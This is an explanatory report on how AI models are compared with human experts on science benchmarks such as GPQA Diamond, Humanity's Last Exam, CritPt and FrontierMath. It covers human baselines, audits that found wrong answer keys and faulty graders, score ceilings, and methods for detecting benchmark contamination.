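GPQA's Diamond subset is usually described as the questions that both experts answered correctly. But experts scored 81% on it, not 100%, so the actual rule must have been looser. Diamond probably also includes some questions that an expert answered incorrectly before recognising the mistake. Selection raised the experts' score but lowered the non-experts' from 34% to 21.9%, which is below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because Diamond includes only questions that most non-experts missed.

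OpenAI's recruits didn't help choose the questions, so their 69.7% doesn't have this bias. Their score is lower than 81%, as expected from the example, though the recruits may also have had less time or less reason to try hard. The design makes this figure the better guide to how a new group of specialists would do, but it is also the least documented figure.

People often quote these figures for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis quotes 65% and 34% for the 198 Diamond questions, on which the same people scored 81% and 22%. The leaderboard page *GPQA Diamond* lists an expert score of about 69% on a test of 448 questions, which seems to combine OpenAI's result on the subset with the size of the main set. When OpenAI introduced a later benchmark, it wrote that GPT-4's score of 39% in November 2023 was below an expert baseline of 70%. That baseline matches the result of OpenAI's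 own test in 2024.

These swaps can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1, averaged over single attempts, which is 12 points above the 65%, 8 above the score of OpenAI's recruits and 4 below that of GPQA's own experts. Even the 8-point lead was uncertain. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points, so the lead was only 1.7 standard errors. Using the same questions for both reduces that error, while differences in ability among an unknown number of experts increase it. The choice of baseline matters less now because GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% is 27 points above the recruits' score and 15 above the GPQA experts' score.

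### One model against three groups of specialists

The experts answered questions only in their own field, while a model answers all of them. No individual scored 81% on the whole Diamond set. The figure combines chemists' answers on chemistry, physicists' on physics and biologists' on biology. OpenAI's results by subject fit a test with 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and only 19 in biology. Consider a physicist who took the whole test, did as well as the average expert in physics and did as well as the average non-expert elsewhere. That person would score about

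(86 × 0.812 + 112 × 0.219)/198 ≈ 48%.

The true figure might be a little higher, because the way the questions were selected lowered the non-experts' score. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, scored 50.3% when Vals AI tested it, so by this estimate it was already about level with an individual specialist on the whole test.

That breadth is an advantage because a chemist with a question about quantum mechanics would otherwise have to find a physicist, and the non-experts' results suggest that searching the web is a poor substitute for asking one. This is the relevant comparison for someone who wants one assistant for several sciences.

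o1's overall lead over the experts is much weaker evidence about depth. It scored 92.8% in physics but only 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, both below the experts' overall 69.7%, so its lead came entirely from physics. OpenAI did not publish the experts' scores by subject, so the chemists may have beaten o1 at chemistry.

Newer models' overall scores leave less room for a hidden weakness in one subject. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven questions. If all seven were in chemistry, or all in physics, it would still have scored 92% in that subject. But if all seven were in biology, it would have scored 63% there, so the overall score can't rule out a weakness in biology.

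Chemistry is a broad field, and a working chemist may know one class of reactions better than almost anyone else. A test of 93 questions can include only a few on any such specialty. GPQA also favours questions that a second and third expert from the same broad field could answer, which tends to exclude knowledge that only a handful of people have. The comparison therefore covers what well-trained people in a field have in common, and little of what each of them knows best.

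Tests within a single science come somewhat closer. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models on eight sets of biology questions, including those in GPQA, and found that the best models exceeded expert baselines on several of the hardest sets. But biology is still a broad field, and the questions have answer keys.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to define "expert-level" as a position on a capability scale. It treated groups of people as if they were models and estimated their capability from published human scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. Domain experts came out at 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81, ahead of the average expert but behind committees of experts, which were at 2.97.

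These positions could easily change, because most groups had only two to four scores. When the lab included common-sense tests, the average person ranked above the domain experts. This happened because the average people had mostly taken those tests, which are easy for humans but have been hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. The lab warns that scoring at "Domain Expert level" doesn't mean a model can replace experts in their work.

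### Humanity's Last Exam has no human baseline

In their preprint on HLE, Phan and colleagues describe a significant gap between current models and human experts on closed-ended academic questions. However, they measured only the models' performance and assumed that experts know the answers, without reporting a score for any group of people taking the exam.

Neither the question writers nor the reviewers can provide a human score for comparison. Writers already know the answers to their own questions, and reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The closest thing to a human test was an audit in which students from leading US universities worked through a sample of questions. The organisers used it to find errors, and published rates of disagreement with the answer key instead of a score for the students.

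It isn't obvious which human experts to test on HLE, because it covers more than a hundred subjects and any individual would do badly on most of it. Someone who knew all the physics, chemistry, biology and medicine in the exam, and nothing else, would score about 27%, half of the 54.8% that the best model on Scale AI's leaderboard has reached. A model that beat that person would show very broad knowledge, but its score wouldn't show that it knew more physics than a physicist.

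Alternatively, the organisers could follow GPQA and give specialists only the questions in their own subject. Outside mathematics, HLE has about 1,475 questions, or roughly 15 per subject. A score of 80% on 15 questions would have a standard error of about 10 points, so the organisers would need to pool results over many subjects, with several people in each. They would also have to decide how narrowly to define a subject, since an ornithologist may never have studied the tendons near a hummingbird's tail.

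The science news site Neuroscience News wrote that an expert in a specific field would "easily" answer the exam's questions in that field. That may be true, but the exam's organisers have published no test of it. They write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance, but "expert-level" here refers to the difficulty of the questions, not to a score that experts have achieved.

### Guidance and common practice

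In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that uses a human baseline should report how many people took part, their fields and qualifications, how they were recruited, and their scores with a measure of uncertainty. It should also disclose differences between the human and AI tests, such as grading people only on questions that match their expertise, as GPQA did. They note that "expert" can be interpreted in many ways and that small samples are a common problem. In their invented example of good reporting, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%.

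OpenAI's 2024 announcement would not meet this standard's minimum requirements because it doesn't give the number of participants, though the standard came out a year later and OpenAI was not assessing a risk. Where a human baseline is not feasible, as may be the case for HLE, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

Human baselines are often missing or poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, who concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support robust comparisons between people and AI.

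Some benchmarks use more careful designs. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, used 24 researchers with direct experience of their assigned tasks. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field first. At least two people then tried each task with equal time and computing budgets and the same AI model to write their code, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt gives a higher baseline than using the average. For example, if two GPQA experts each had an independent 65% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.35² ≈ 0.88).

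In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validated and statistically robust baselines for comparing AI with people. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to define precisely what they measure, because the definition limits what they can claim. One of its examples is "a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions".

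That definition fits GPQA Diamond well and is much narrower than "PhD-level intelligence" or "better than PhDs at science". The evidence supports a strong claim within that definition. The best models answer about 96% of the 198 multiple-choice questions correctly, while two groups of specialists scored 70% and 81% in their own fields.

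## What experts found when they checked the questions and answers

Every comparison so far assumes that the answer key is correct. Since 2025, several groups have asked specialists to work through the questions again, mainly those in HLE and CritPt, and have found far more faults than one would expect in exams that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. HLE's faults are partly due to how its organisers selected the questions.

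### How filtering against models concentrates errors

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them (5%). Current models can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions. The organisers keep only the questions that models get wrong according to the key, which removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. All 50 faulty questions remain, because a model that solves one correctly is marked wrong. The finished exam has 240 questions, and 50 of them (21%) have wrong keys.

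More generally, if a share *e* of the candidates have wrong keys and models solve a share *q* of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

*e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)).

The share of faulty questions rises as the models used for filtering improve. If the models could solve 95% of the sound questions, faulty questions that made up 5% of the set before filtering would make up 51% of the finished exam. The formula slightly overstates this share because a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the question's writer, and the filter then removes the question.

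HLE's filter was about as strict as the one in the example. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions (19%) passed. If every faulty question passed, an error rate of just over 3% among the attempts would have produced an error rate of 18% among the questions that passed. Human reviewers could then catch errors, although they did not have to verify every solution in full. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, their review cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates before the final selection.

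The filter probably also affects how people write questions. Someone who wants a $5,000 prize may revise a question until every model fails, which can happen because the question is ambiguous and not only because it is difficult.

### The dispute over biology and chemistry

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE while testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions, and published an audit in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used an agent called Crow and independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions in the two subjects. They found support in the literature for about half of the official answers and judged that about 20% depended on interpretation. The remaining 29% (±3.7 points) conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers.

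FutureHouse describes its 3.7-point margin of error as a 95% interval, which looks too narrow. That precision would require a random sample of nearly 580 questions. With a sample of 150, 3.7 points is one standard error, so the real 95% margin may be about twice as wide.

One disputed question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse pointed out that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave out oganesson, and that chemists expect it to be a solid and perhaps too reactive to count as noble. A chemist who named the rarest natural noble gas would get no credit.

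Another question was how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse concluded from the US standard that the one-hour limit applies only to vials and that ampoules must be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse traced the likely mistake to a misleading slide in an online presentation. AI search tools often find the same slide and give the same wrong answer as the key, so a faulty key can raise a score as well as lower it.

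FutureHouse blamed the wrong answers on the requirement that models fail the questions, which it believed encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported.

HLE's organisers responded by running their own check. In a revised version of their preprint, Phan and colleagues report an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They attribute much of the difference between the 18% and FutureHouse's 29% to how disagreements were counted. Their rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. They add that such rates are normal for difficult expert benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree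 about complex health topics.

The two sides' data are therefore closer than their headline figures, and 25% is within FutureHouse's margin if that margin is really seven points. They disagree mostly about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. The organisers may well be right about physicians, but that doesn't make the questions acceptable, because the organisers' own rules required a single unambiguous answer that experts in the field accept. A model that gives the same answer as a qualified dissenter is still marked wrong.

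### A corrected version of the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops models that take the exam. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and the worked explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts rechecked the questions where the models disagreed badly with the answer key. At this stage, 668 questions passed without changes. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the rest, with suggestions from AI models, and internal experts chose the final versions. They repaired 1,143 questions and set aside 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether the question or answer was sound.

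Many of the repairs changed only the worked explanation, which has no effect on scores, so the 73% figure does not mean that 73% of HLE is faulty. Of the answers that were themselves at fault, about 70% in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine were simply incorrect. For example, one question asked where in the brain the damage is in a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. The official answer was the reticular formation, and the reviewers changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve's control centre is.

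Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
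| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points on the full set, and their ranking stayed the same. Because unchanged questions add nothing to a model's full-set gain, dividing that gain by its gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed. This is 9.95/38.04 ≈ 26% for GPT-5.2, and the figure is the same for four of the other models. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the wording or the answer that the reviewers could repair.

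Once corrected, these questions were easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, but only about 40% of the unchanged ones (calculated from the table and the 26%). The filtering calculation predicts this difference, because a sound question got into HLE only if the models of 2024 got it wrong, while a faulty one could get in even if it was easy. There are other possible causes, though. The unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers. And because the reviewers saw models' solutions while making repairs, some corrections may have brought the answer key closer to what models tend to answer.

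The faults also made models look more overconfident than they are. HLE's organisers ask each model how confident it is in its answer, and reported that most models were confidently wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, because in many of those cases the model had been right to be confident.

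This review was weak on physics. Of the physics questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers approved the wording of only 30% and left most of the rest as uncertain. A later audit focused on physics.

### An audit of six physics benchmarks

Physicists who use AI models in their work often report that the models are very capable, yet the same models scored low on physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. The team, mostly at Yale University and the trading firm Jump Trading, recruited faculty members and graduate researchers to review questions in their own fields. The paper sorts the models' failures into three kinds. In a model error, the question and answer key are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the grader rejects its answer. In a benchmark error, the answer key is wrong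 or the question is ambiguous, inconsistent or missing a necessary assumption.

Of the six benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for CritPt, for the physics part of HLE, and for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
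|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 that it failed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 that it failed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE physics | 98 that it failed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

The reviewers examined 250 failures on the first four benchmarks and blamed the model for only 12. Grader errors are unknown for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt because the original verdicts on individual answers were unavailable.

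A PHYBench problem shows how a grader can fail. Three identical balls sit on a smooth surface, touching each other, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top and pushes them apart. Each ball has weight *P*, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the key has √6*P*/18. These are the same, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows:

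*P*/(3√6) = √6*P*/(3 × 6) = √6*P*/18 ≈ 0.136*P*.

PHYBench's grader compares the form of the two expressions, and it gave the model zero.

A reviewer had to clarify the question in CritPt's Challenge 44. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet in which a quantum spin at each point of a honeycomb lattice interacts with its neighbours. The task is to count the states that share the lowest energy, count how many of them belong to a particular class, and give their energy to three decimal places. The problem set the strength of every interaction to 1 but did not give the formula for the energy. Physicists write that formula with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two of these together, so using spin operators gives an energy ½ × ½ = ¼ as large. An AI model that solved the problem correctly but used the other convention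 from the problem's author would get both counts right and the energy wrong by a factor of four. It would receive no credit, because CritPt requires every part to be right. The reviewer added the formula with Pauli matrices, which specifies the convention without making the physics easier.

### How far the corrected physics scores can be trusted

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on all six benchmarks, and much higher on some. The last column shows the average number of correct answers in one pass through the test, which is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

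| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol's score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

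The model's score on HLE physics rose by 31 points because the team removed 86 of the 202 questions, and the model had been getting nearly all of those 86 wrong. It gave no more correct answers than before. The team ran the model up to five times on each question, allowing tools in the fifth attempt, and reviewed only the questions it never got right. Some of the 104 unreviewed questions probably have faults too, and the model may have got those right by matching a wrong answer key or guessing what an ambiguous question meant. If 20 of them were faulty and the team had removed those as well, the corrected score would be about 74%.

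The reviewers also disagreed on some questions. Physics PhD students did this part of the review, and they could see an AI-generated preliminary review. Two students independently judged 84 of the 98 HLE failures. They disagreed on 24, and on 13 of these one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement. If the third reviewer had wrongly blamed the question in all 13 cases, the corrected score should have been about 71%. Including the 20 hypothetical faults among the unreviewed questions as well lowers it to 65%, which is well below the published 78.7% but still far above 47.3%.

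CMT-Benchmark provides cleaner evidence. Specialists reviewed all 50 problems, whether or not the model had solved them, and outlined their own approach before reading the official solution. They repaired 29 problems and dropped only one. The same grader marked the answers before and after the revisions, and the model's score still rose by 26 points.

CritPt had the most striking rise, from 32.3% to 87.5%, but little of it came from repairing questions. The 32.3% is Artificial Analysis' result on all 70 challenges. When Ansari and colleagues ran the model on the 56 challenges they reviewed, it scored 82.6% before they made any changes. Using fewer challenges can't explain this gap, because 32.3% of 70 is about 22.6 correct answers, and even if all of those were among the 56, the score would be only about 40%.

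At least 42 points of the difference must therefore come from how the two groups ran and graded the test. CritPt's makers keep their solutions private, so the reviewers derived their own and used an AI judge instead of CritPt's script to check the model's answers against them. Ansari and colleagues suspect that the official grader rejects correct answers, as PHYBench's does, but wrong official solutions or different tools could also explain the difference. The reviewers' solutions could also be too favourable to the model, because only one reviewer worked on each problem and could use AI assistance. If the reviewer and the model made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed.

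Anthropic's results on CritPt support the higher figure. According to Ansari and colleagues, the company had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic was testing its own product and used a different judge, but both groups, working separately, got scores in the high eighties. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 14 challenges that the Yale-led team left out, it would score 69% on the team's key, more than twice its official score.

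All these figures are for the original CritPt, not the revised CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis counts only the 40 hardest problems in v2, which is another case of filtering against models. If four of the 70 problems still had faults, for example, all four would probably be among the 40, and the error rate would rise from 6% to 10%.

The audit also found some real weaknesses in the model. One HLE problem was to add up three numbers that describe the symmetry of certain particle-physics diagrams. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but added up their reciprocals instead. In another, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where fragments of an exploding projectile land, although the fragments may land at different times. Across the six corrected benchmarks, the model gave fewer than two acceptable answers in four attempts on 45 of 462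 questions.

### FrontierMath and Epoch AI's reviews

Physics problems often depend on unstated conventions, but reviews also found many errors in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted its unpublished problems for Epoch AI, with financial support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, 135 of 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

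Epoch AI has since begun to audit other organisations' tests. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced the launch of Benchmark Reviews in October, as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The reviews label benchmarks as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to decide.

### The score ceiling

How high a fully competent test-taker could score depends on how many questions are faulty. If a share *e* of them are, and the test-taker matches the key on a share *m* of those, the score ceiling is

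1 − *e* + *em*.

*m* is close to zero for a question with a wrong answer key, and about one half for an ambiguous question with two defensible answers.

On HLE, the organisers' disagreement rate of 15.4% suggests a ceiling of about 85% on scores. The corrections in HLE-Verified suggest a ceiling of about 79%, if 26% of the text-only questions had faults and a perfect test-taker matched the old answer key on a fifth of them, as the best models did. Wrong answers among the questions that Zhai and colleagues left as uncertain would lower it further. The best published scores, 61% without tools and 65% with them, are therefore probably 15 to 25 points below the ceiling, though they are 35 to 40 points below 100%. In physics, the models are closer to the ceiling. If all 86 questions that the Yale-led team removed are faulty and nobody can match their keys, the ceiling is 116/202 = 57%, and GPT-5.6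 Sol had already scored 47%.

None of these audits covered GPQA Diamond, but its ceiling should be much higher because its makers selected questions on which experts agreed. This has the opposite effect to filtering against models. Suppose again that 5% of the candidates have wrong keys. Experts choose the official answer 70% of the time if it is right and 25% of the time, the rate for blind guessing, if it is wrong. If both experts must choose it, the share of wrong keys falls to

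(0.05 × 0.25²)/(0.05 × 0.25² + 0.95 × 0.7²) ≈ 0.7%,

or one or two questions in 198. The true number is probably higher. Experts may share a misconception, and Diamond seems to include some questions on which one expert was wrong at first.

The best models' scores provide a second estimate of the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, missing about seven questions. If it got no credit on any question with a wrong key, at most about seven keys are wrong, and the ceiling is at least 96%. Together, the two estimates put the ceiling between about 96% and 99%, so the top models have reached or nearly reached it. The second estimate fails if a model has memorised wrong answers from the key, because it would then score above the true ceiling.

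### Effects on levels, rankings and trends

Faulty questions mostly make good models look worse than they are. If a model solves a share *t* of the sound questions, its expected score is

*s* = (1 − *e*)*t* + *em*,

so it loses *e*(*t* − *m*). With 18% of questions faulty and *m* = 0, a model that can solve 20% of the sound questions loses less than 4 points, while one that can solve 80% loses more than 14. The bias therefore grows as models improve. It can go the other way when a model matches a wrong key, as with the ampoule, and audits that review only a model's failures can't detect this.

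Wrong answer keys distort rankings less than faulty grading does, because they usually lower every model's score. Corrections didn't change the order of the seven models in HLE-Verified or the six that Ansari and colleagues tested on CritPt. Faulty grading can affect models unequally because they write their answers differently. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After the corrections they scored 89.9% and 90.2%, so the 20-point lead came almost entirely from the grading. The corrected sets slightly favour GPT-5.6 Sol, because on four of the six benchmarks the team looked for faulty questions only among those that model had failed.

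By the same formula, faulty questions make progress look smaller than it is. If models went from solving 20% of the sound questions to solving 80%, the score on a test with 18% faulty questions would rise by 49 points instead of 60. It would then level off at 82% even if the models kept improving, and that plateau in the test could be mistaken for a limit of AI. Correcting the questions, in contrast, makes scores jump without any new model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CritPt rose by 55 points between Artificial Analysis' test and the Yale-led one, slightly more than twice the 27-point gap between it and the weakest of the six models on the original test.

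## Tests of whether models have already seen the answers

Contamination, meaning a model's exposure to benchmark questions or answers in training or during the test, tends to raise its score, whereas faulty answer keys mostly lower a good model's score. GPQA has been public since late 2023 and HLE since early 2025, so today's models could easily have been exposed to both. That alone doesn't show that their scores are inflated, because exposure to a question doesn't always help a model answer it. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for copies of six multiple-choice tests and found between 1% and 47% of the questions, depending on the test. Models did significantly better on the copied questions in two of the tests, but hardly any better on those in MMLU.

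### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a model to see benchmark questions before a test is through copies in its training text. People repost the questions on data-hosting sites, in code repositories and in papers, and developers collect training text from the web. Others discuss the answers in forums, often in different words. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, also count a reworded or translated question as a copy, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented both kinds of copy.

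Even when a benchmark's questions are kept private, a model can learn the answers in other ways. If experts write secret genetics questions from published case reports, the model may have been trained on those reports. If a question asks for a prediction and somebody has since made the discovery, a newer model can recall it. Training on many similar questions can also teach a model the pattern of a test. Synthetic training data makes this more likely, since a developer may ask an AI model to write thousands of problems in the style of a benchmark, and some will be close to the originals.

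Repeated tuning against a test leaks information even if nobody sees the answers. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score nearly two points above the average. The developer will probably release that one. Private tests have the same weakness if their organisers report enough scores. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

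Finally, a model with web access can find the answers during the test, however carefully its developer cleaned the training data.

### Searching the training data

The standard check is for text overlap, which means searching the training text for runs of consecutive words or characters from each question. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) applied an overlap search to three public collections of text. In one that ends in 2022, it found 27.7% of MMLU's questions and none of GPQA's, because GPQA didn't exist yet. In a web crawl from January 2025, it found 0.89% of GPQA's questions, or four questions if the search used the main set of 448. That is very few, but a single crawl is only part of the text a developer collects.

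Overlap checks also miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many they miss using Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They searched that data for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. Every question in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of questions in the harder CodeForces set. They then tried to remove the duplicates with filters that developers have described. The best filter removed 6.5% of them, and the one Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1%. The Olmo data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, although Olmo's developers had filtered the data. The developers have since fixed this mistake, which outsiders could find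 only because the data was public.

The team tested how such duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. When the duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, so the model seems to have learned MuSR more than the general skill. The related test is a weak control, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on it. None of these training experiments used graduate-level science questions.

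Some benchmark makers add a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can then remove every document containing the code from their training data, and outsiders can test whether a model can reproduce it. The marker doesn't help with copies of the questions that leave it out. A model that reproduces the code was trained on a file containing it, but may not have memorized any answers.

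### Probing the model itself

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has already seen a benchmark. One method gives the model the opening of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such tests usually pair a prompt with an altered version of the text, to distinguish memory from a good guess. It also examines whether they still work on recent models, which may work out the missing words by reasoning, or may have safeguards that stop them from reciting text they remember.

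Different methods can give very different contamination rates for the same benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a cautious web search and found that 13.8% of MMLU's questions were contaminated. When it asked six frontier models to reconstruct the questions, it found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of them. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many answers the models memorised.

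Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to words, which tend to be higher for text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. They added half the questions from each of six benchmarks, including GPQA, to the training data, with worked answers from a stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.6% on GPQA after this training, compared with 40.3% after the same training without the leaked questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, scoring 42.8% with the leak and 39.2% without it.

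They rated each detector by how often it ranks a leaked question above one that did not leak, so 50% is chance. The best detector averaged 89% across the six benchmarks. They then briefly trained Qwen on clean questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The best detector's score fell to 80%, and another's fell from 75% to 61%. The benefit of the leak mostly survived. The model still scored 45.7% on GPQA, against 41.4% for one that had the same two stages of training without the leak. The team traced the drop in detection to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can change a model. Without clipping, the detector that had fallen to 61% lost only two points.

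Detection worked even less well when the leak came at the end of training. Four models that could already reason at length gained 2 to 9 points on GPQA from the leak, but nearly all the detectors performed close to chance. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the leaked ones no longer stood out. A negative result from these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers. The experiment can't show how much frontier models have gained from leaks, because these models were small and their exposure was deliberate and concentrated.

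### Reworded questions, new questions and private sets

An evaluator can check whether a model's score falls when memory no longer helps, for example by rewording questions or changing their numbers so that the remembered answers are wrong. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded ARC, a set of school science questions, and found that two small models became less accurate. Memory is only one possible explanation, because a paraphrase can be less clear than the original, and a model may depend on familiar phrasing without remembering the answer. The test can also miss contamination, since a model that learned from reworded copies may do well on another rewording. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring, so that evaluators can't pick the ones that give the result they expect.

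Another way is to write questions after the model's training data ends. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used an AI model to turn theorems from dated physics and mathematics papers into 1,643 problems, each with more than five steps. They tested eight models and compared problems from papers before and after each model's cutoff date. They also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the summaries of 400 of the papers. Three models took both tests:

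| Model | Physics problems, before → after cutoff | Fill-in-the-blank, before → after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.8% → 40.5% | 49.7% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.6% → 26.7% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.3% → 16.8% | 34.2% → 32.7% |

All eight models did better on physics problems from papers they could not have read. Across both subjects, the average gain was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8. The interval was calculated as if the models were independent, but they all answered the same problems, so slightly easier problems in later months would have raised every model's score. The small drops on the fill-in-the-blank questions could be chance, but three other models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on a similar set.

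These results suggest that having read a paper helps a model complete the paper's sentences but doesn't help it much to solve a problem based on the paper. They don't measure the effect of leaked questions, because none of the problems existed when developers trained the models. They also show that the result of a before-and-after test depends on the type of question. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had dropped after the cutoff, but the drop disappeared when the team had an AI model rewrite the problems. On another programming test, *InteractBench* (2026) found only gradual changes by year of release for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

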